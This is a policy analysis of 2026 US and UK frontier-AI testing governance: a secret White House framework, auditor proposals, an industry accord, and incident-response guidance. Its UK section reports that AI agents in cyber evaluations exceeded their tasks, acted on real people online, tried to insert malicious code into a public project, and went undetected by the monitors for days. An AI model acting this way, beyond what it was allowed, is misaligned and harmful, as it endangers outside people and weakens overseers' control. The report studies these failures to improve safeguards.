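On August 3, two days after the deadline in Trump's order, the White House said it had finalized the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House didn't release the text or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

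Constantin also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself wasn't. Trump had ordered a classified benchmarking process, which explains why the metrics are secret. His order doesn't prevent the White House from publishing the rest, such as how a company applies, how long a review takes and who can be a trusted partner. The White House doesn't appear to have explained why it kept those details private.

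Some details of the framework leaked after a meeting with large technology companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. This is reasonable as long as those models trail the leading closed ones by several months, since the government would already have seen similar abilities. If an open model took the lead, the exemption would be a serious gap.

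Twenty-eight groups wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The groups also argued that Congress needed the framework because it was considering its own rules for frontier models.

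They also argued that keeping the framework secret favors large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that knows the rules can schedule a 30-day review before a launch, while a small one may learn about the review only when it is ready to release. The reported exemption weakens this argument for some open-source developers, but they can't tell whether their next model will still qualify because the text is unpublished.

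The next day CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. The reviews seem to have gone ahead, since in September the White House asked that new models be kept from the UK institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them. It dropped that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

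### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its test questions, they could end up in models' training data. Realistic cyber tests may also include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If a threshold were published, developers would know how to stay just below it, and hostile governments would know which abilities the United States worries about most. Companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if their trade secrets might come out.

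DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released on October 28, is a milder example. It is the first product of Scale's agreement with the center, made when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. The center chose the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the test data was held back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

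DualChem has 600 questions, chosen by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. They cover designing molecules, making them and managing chemical information. The questions could come from an ordinary chemist or someone planning an attack, whereas earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached about 67%. That gap may matter more than it seems to. If a procedure had five steps and a model got each one right independently, a model with 50% accuracy would get all five right about 3% of the time, and one with 67% accuracy about 14% of the time. (An attacker who could check each step would do better with either model.)

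Models usually answered questions even when they recognized that the questions could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could use this finding to improve its safeguards without seeing any of the questions.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A benchmark can't measure this directly because no novices take part, but it can show which models are worth an uplift study.

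The center's work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for secure computing, might make it easier for outsiders to check secret tests. The two are studying how to run an evaluation while the data, the model or the benchmark stays confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). In general, such methods let a researcher send a calculation to where the secret material is stored and get back only the result. An outside team could count the wrong answers in a classified answer key without reading the questions. The work is still research, and NIST hasn't said that anyone will apply it to the NSA's tests.

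### What outsiders can't check

None of this justifies keeping the procedures secret. Without knowing them, the public can't interpret even a simple announcement that a new model has passed its review. The model may be weak at hacking, or the threshold may be so high that no current model reaches it. The testers may have done too little to elicit the model's capabilities or given it too small a computing budget.

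An outside expert who knew the budget, the tools and the number of trials could judge how much weight to give the result. The center's draft on benchmarks advises evaluators to report such details. The NSA may follow all of that advice, but outsiders cannot tell.

Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats companies equally. Officials could ask one developer for the full 30 days and another for three, and a competitor would have no rule to cite. A rural hospital that didn't become a trusted partner couldn't find out what it was missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared this to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation even though they don't publish customers' accounts.

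### Proposals for independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, has published two proposals for outside checks, one for the government's secret tests and one for companies' own tests.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA helps set the standard for a covered model and its director also decides which models meet it, which leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to notice the agency's mistakes. Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final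 decision.

Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be fairly easy because it wouldn't reveal anything about the tests.

The plan's weakness is that these research centers would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The national security agencies also want to use the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump told them to make the most advanced ones widely available to their staff. The assessors could still catch technical errors, which is what Liu mainly wants from them, but would be less likely to challenge a policy that the department favored. Their work would also take up part of an already short review period.

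The second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), is about private auditors. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh write that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators the companies choose. That is an exaggeration, since the British and American institutes also run tests, but the public rarely sees what the American institute finds in American models.

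One proposal is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies to pay them, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning auditors is the most important of these because an auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if accredited. Under this plan, an auditor who gave a company an unfavorable report would still get its next assignment from the clearinghouse.

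But paying the fees would be voluntary, so the companies that most needed an audit could stay out. The clearinghouse could also become political. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the technical work.

### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, the day after that proposal came out, the White House chose a looser arrangement. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on controls for frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the model during training and use, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee everything.

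The accord covers more than the June order. Companies are to monitor biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and their models' "alignment", roughly whether a model does what its developer intends. They should also make sure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Loss of control is therefore back on the government's agenda, after Lutnick had left it out of the center's tasks for American models, but the companies are to check for it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

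In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, started work under a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). CISA, one of the three agencies Trump had put in charge of the framework, wasn't a member. Experts warned that its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

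That month Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and test models more rigorously, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Two days later, CISA and the NSA recommended independent testing of frontier systems in voluntary guidance, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

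The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted. The list of companies now named SpaceX in place of xAI. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The roadmap is the only item that the companies are to announce. Each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that Garcia and Siegel Singh had criticized. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company can meet the deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

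## The UK's 2026 pause in cyber testing and guidance on evaluation incidents

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out everything it can do, so the test itself can be dangerous. In late July 2026, AI agents in one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations acted against real people and organizations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and in October it said that most of its evaluation work could resume.

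### What happened in July

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. Staff tested seven models across 122 runs. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and July 28, an agent went beyond its task and acted on the live internet.

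The institute counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and failed because a human maintainer refused to approve it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being careful, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

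The agents didn't have to escape the sandbox to reach the internet, because the institute had deliberately given them access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The sandbox protected the institute's other systems, which no agent tried to attack, but it didn't protect people outside the institute.

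In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went too far in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge. Nobody had told the agents to limit what they did online or to avoid deceiving people. It hadn't been clear that earlier models needed such instructions. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models, and it conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

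Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares of runs, 21% and 3%, shouldn't be treated as rates because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

The other five models did not do this in their 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each if the institute divided them evenly. A model that misbehaved in one run out of five would still have about a 13% chance of no incidents in nine runs. The results therefore show that two models could behave this way, but they are little evidence of how often any model would. AISI also couldn't tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

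### The pause and the three changes

On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour, but the first unsanctioned actions could have happened three days earlier. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The institute then promised to make three changes before it resumed its highest-risk cyber evaluations:

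- **Internet access:** Staff have to justify giving agents access to the internet, which had been the default in cyber tests, and can restrict it in detail. The institute's other evaluations already had such restrictions.
- **Live monitoring:** New monitoring can flag or block an action outside the task while the test is running.
- **Test design:** Evaluators assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

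None of these changes requires evaluators to leave the developers' filters on, so the institute can still test a model's full ability.

On October 1, the AI Security Institute reported that it had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume "most evaluation activity". It called this the first phase of the work, so some tests were probably still on hold.

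Just over nine weeks had passed since the alert. The pause had kept the institute from running its riskiest tests while Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing more capable models. The institute still published during that time, and on September 28 it released its finding about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from the institute, which has an interest in looking competent. It described what happened as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". This slightly overstates its role, since it wasn't testing for this behaviour and found it through a security alarm. Its detailed account of its own mistakes is more convincing. In August it was checking its past evaluations for similar cases and discussing the scope of an independent review with METR.

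### What a test without internet access can show

An agent tested without internet access can't look things up, download new tools or write to people, as a real attacker can. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that a real attack would fail. Success is more informative, because an agent that completes a simulated attack without internet access could probably also do it with access. The test result is roughly a lower bound on what the model can do.

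Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on December 2 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range the institute had built. The result is more worrying if the institute restricted the models' internet access.

Evaluators can also still compare models as long as every model faces the same restrictions. Comparisons over time are harder. If one model had open internet access in June and another had only a few approved sites in November, the difference between their scores reflects both the models and the rules. The institute could separate the two effects by rerunning some older models under the new rules. Either way, evaluators should report the internet rules and computing budget with each score.

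A restricted test is the better measurement in one respect, because it prevents agents from looking up the answers on the open web, which the US center had caught some doing. The center's compromise, allowing software downloads and access to approved sites, would give the UK institute's agents most of the tools they need.

Approved sites don't help evaluators test attacks that depend on deceiving people. Evaluators have to simulate those people as well, and a model may notice that they aren't real and behave differently. Open internet access avoids that problem but exposes real people to the agent.

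Live monitoring also affects the results, because evaluators have to decide how to score runs that the monitor stops. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of 20 runs and fails in eight, and the monitor blocks the other four. Counting the blocked runs as failures gives a success rate of 40%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If all four would have succeeded, the true rate is 60%. Evaluators should report blocked runs separately, since an agent willing to break the rules may also be the most likely to succeed.

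### The American practices for incidents

In October 2026 the US center at NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA jointly issued voluntary advice on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale noted that it especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Developers lend these models to government testers, so the center has as much reason as any company to follow the advice.

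The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits matters because the UK institute hadn't explicitly forbidden what its agents did. An event can be an incident even if it affects nobody outside the organization. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become an incident but foreseeably could have.

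If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies consider the agent's actions instructed, so hijacking alone isn't a control incident. It's less clear how to count an agent that follows instructions left by another agent, as happened in July. The July case would qualify anyway because of what the first agent did, but two people counting incidents could get different totals.

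The ten practices fall into five stages. The UK institute's response came before the American document, but it is a useful case to compare with it:

| Stage | Practices | The UK institute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff and clear procedures | Open internet access, few explicit limits for agents |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checks on the monitors themselves | General security monitoring, up to three days after the first actions |
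| Respond | Keeping and analyzing evidence; shutting down the activity | All runs stopped within an hour, then all 122 reviewed |
| Recover | Stronger containment, verified before agents restart | Highest-risk tests paused until three changes were in place |
| Report | Contact with affected parties; notice to government; public information | Affected parties contacted, public report in August |

By this standard, the institute did badly at preparing for an incident and detecting it, and fairly well once it knew.

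Much of the advice on preparation would have helped in July. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling agents exactly where their task ends and allowing them to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. They also recommend infrastructure that evaluators use once and discard, and limits on communication between agents. Both measures would make tests safer and help keep the runs independent, making the statistics more reliable.

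The agencies want evaluators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how a system is set up. They therefore advise evaluators to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them. They make an exception for AI attackers that could harm critical systems if they strayed from the task.

The agencies' advice on severity is less developed. They say each organization should decide in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss and how to score its severity, but they list severity scores among topics for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may report an event that another would consider too minor.

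### The May workshop and NIST's report

NIST had started collecting views on incidents before the July case. More than 400 people took part in its May 14, 2026, workshop for AI developers, incident responders, operators of critical infrastructure and others. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented the subject as part of the Action Plan's task on incident response. Raunak worked at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon at the center.

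Another set of slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange between companies, researchers, governments and civil society to learn from each other. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about a qualifying event. The UK institute's public account was information sharing, and the institute could decide what to include. A reporting system needs an agreed definition of a qualifying event, and it works poorly if companies can choose not to report. The October practices include notifying the government, but only voluntarily.

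NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on November 2. Its scope includes unintended actions by AI systems, a category that includes the July incident. NIST plans more work on monitoring, on collecting evidence, and on how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

Responsibility was fairly easy to assign in July because the UK institute had designed the test, switched off the filters and found the problem. It contacted the people affected and investigated with the developers. Assigning responsibility would be harder if a company had bought an agent from one supplier and run it on another's servers. Each of the three might have only part of the evidence and expect another to contact the people affected.

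An evaluator who needs instructions now will get more from the October practices, which came out two weeks before IR 8621.

### A safety pause and a political pause

The UK institute paused some cyber tests because they had become unsafe. It said so publicly, listed the changes it had to make, and announced when it had made them. It continued to issue guidance, and on October 12 it published its technical priorities for developers.

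The misuse guidance, AI 800-1, probably stalled because political priorities changed. Unlike the UK pause, this delay didn't follow a testing incident, and NIST hasn't said what would have to happen before it finishes the document. Politics didn't stop American guidance in general, since the center issued the incident practices and the uplift draft that fall.

Two interruptions in 2026 were more openly political, though they affected reporting and access instead of guidance. The center's public reports were reportedly paused in June, and in September the White House asked that new models be kept from the UK institute. The official who defended that request gave reasons other than the July incident, which could easily have justified it because the UK institute was still working on its security at the time.

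A government could still use safety as an excuse to stop a test whose results it disliked. Outsiders can guard against this by asking what has to change before the test resumes. The UK institute answered that question in August, and by October it had to account for each promise. Outsiders still can't inspect the new controls themselves, which is a good reason to publish METR's review.
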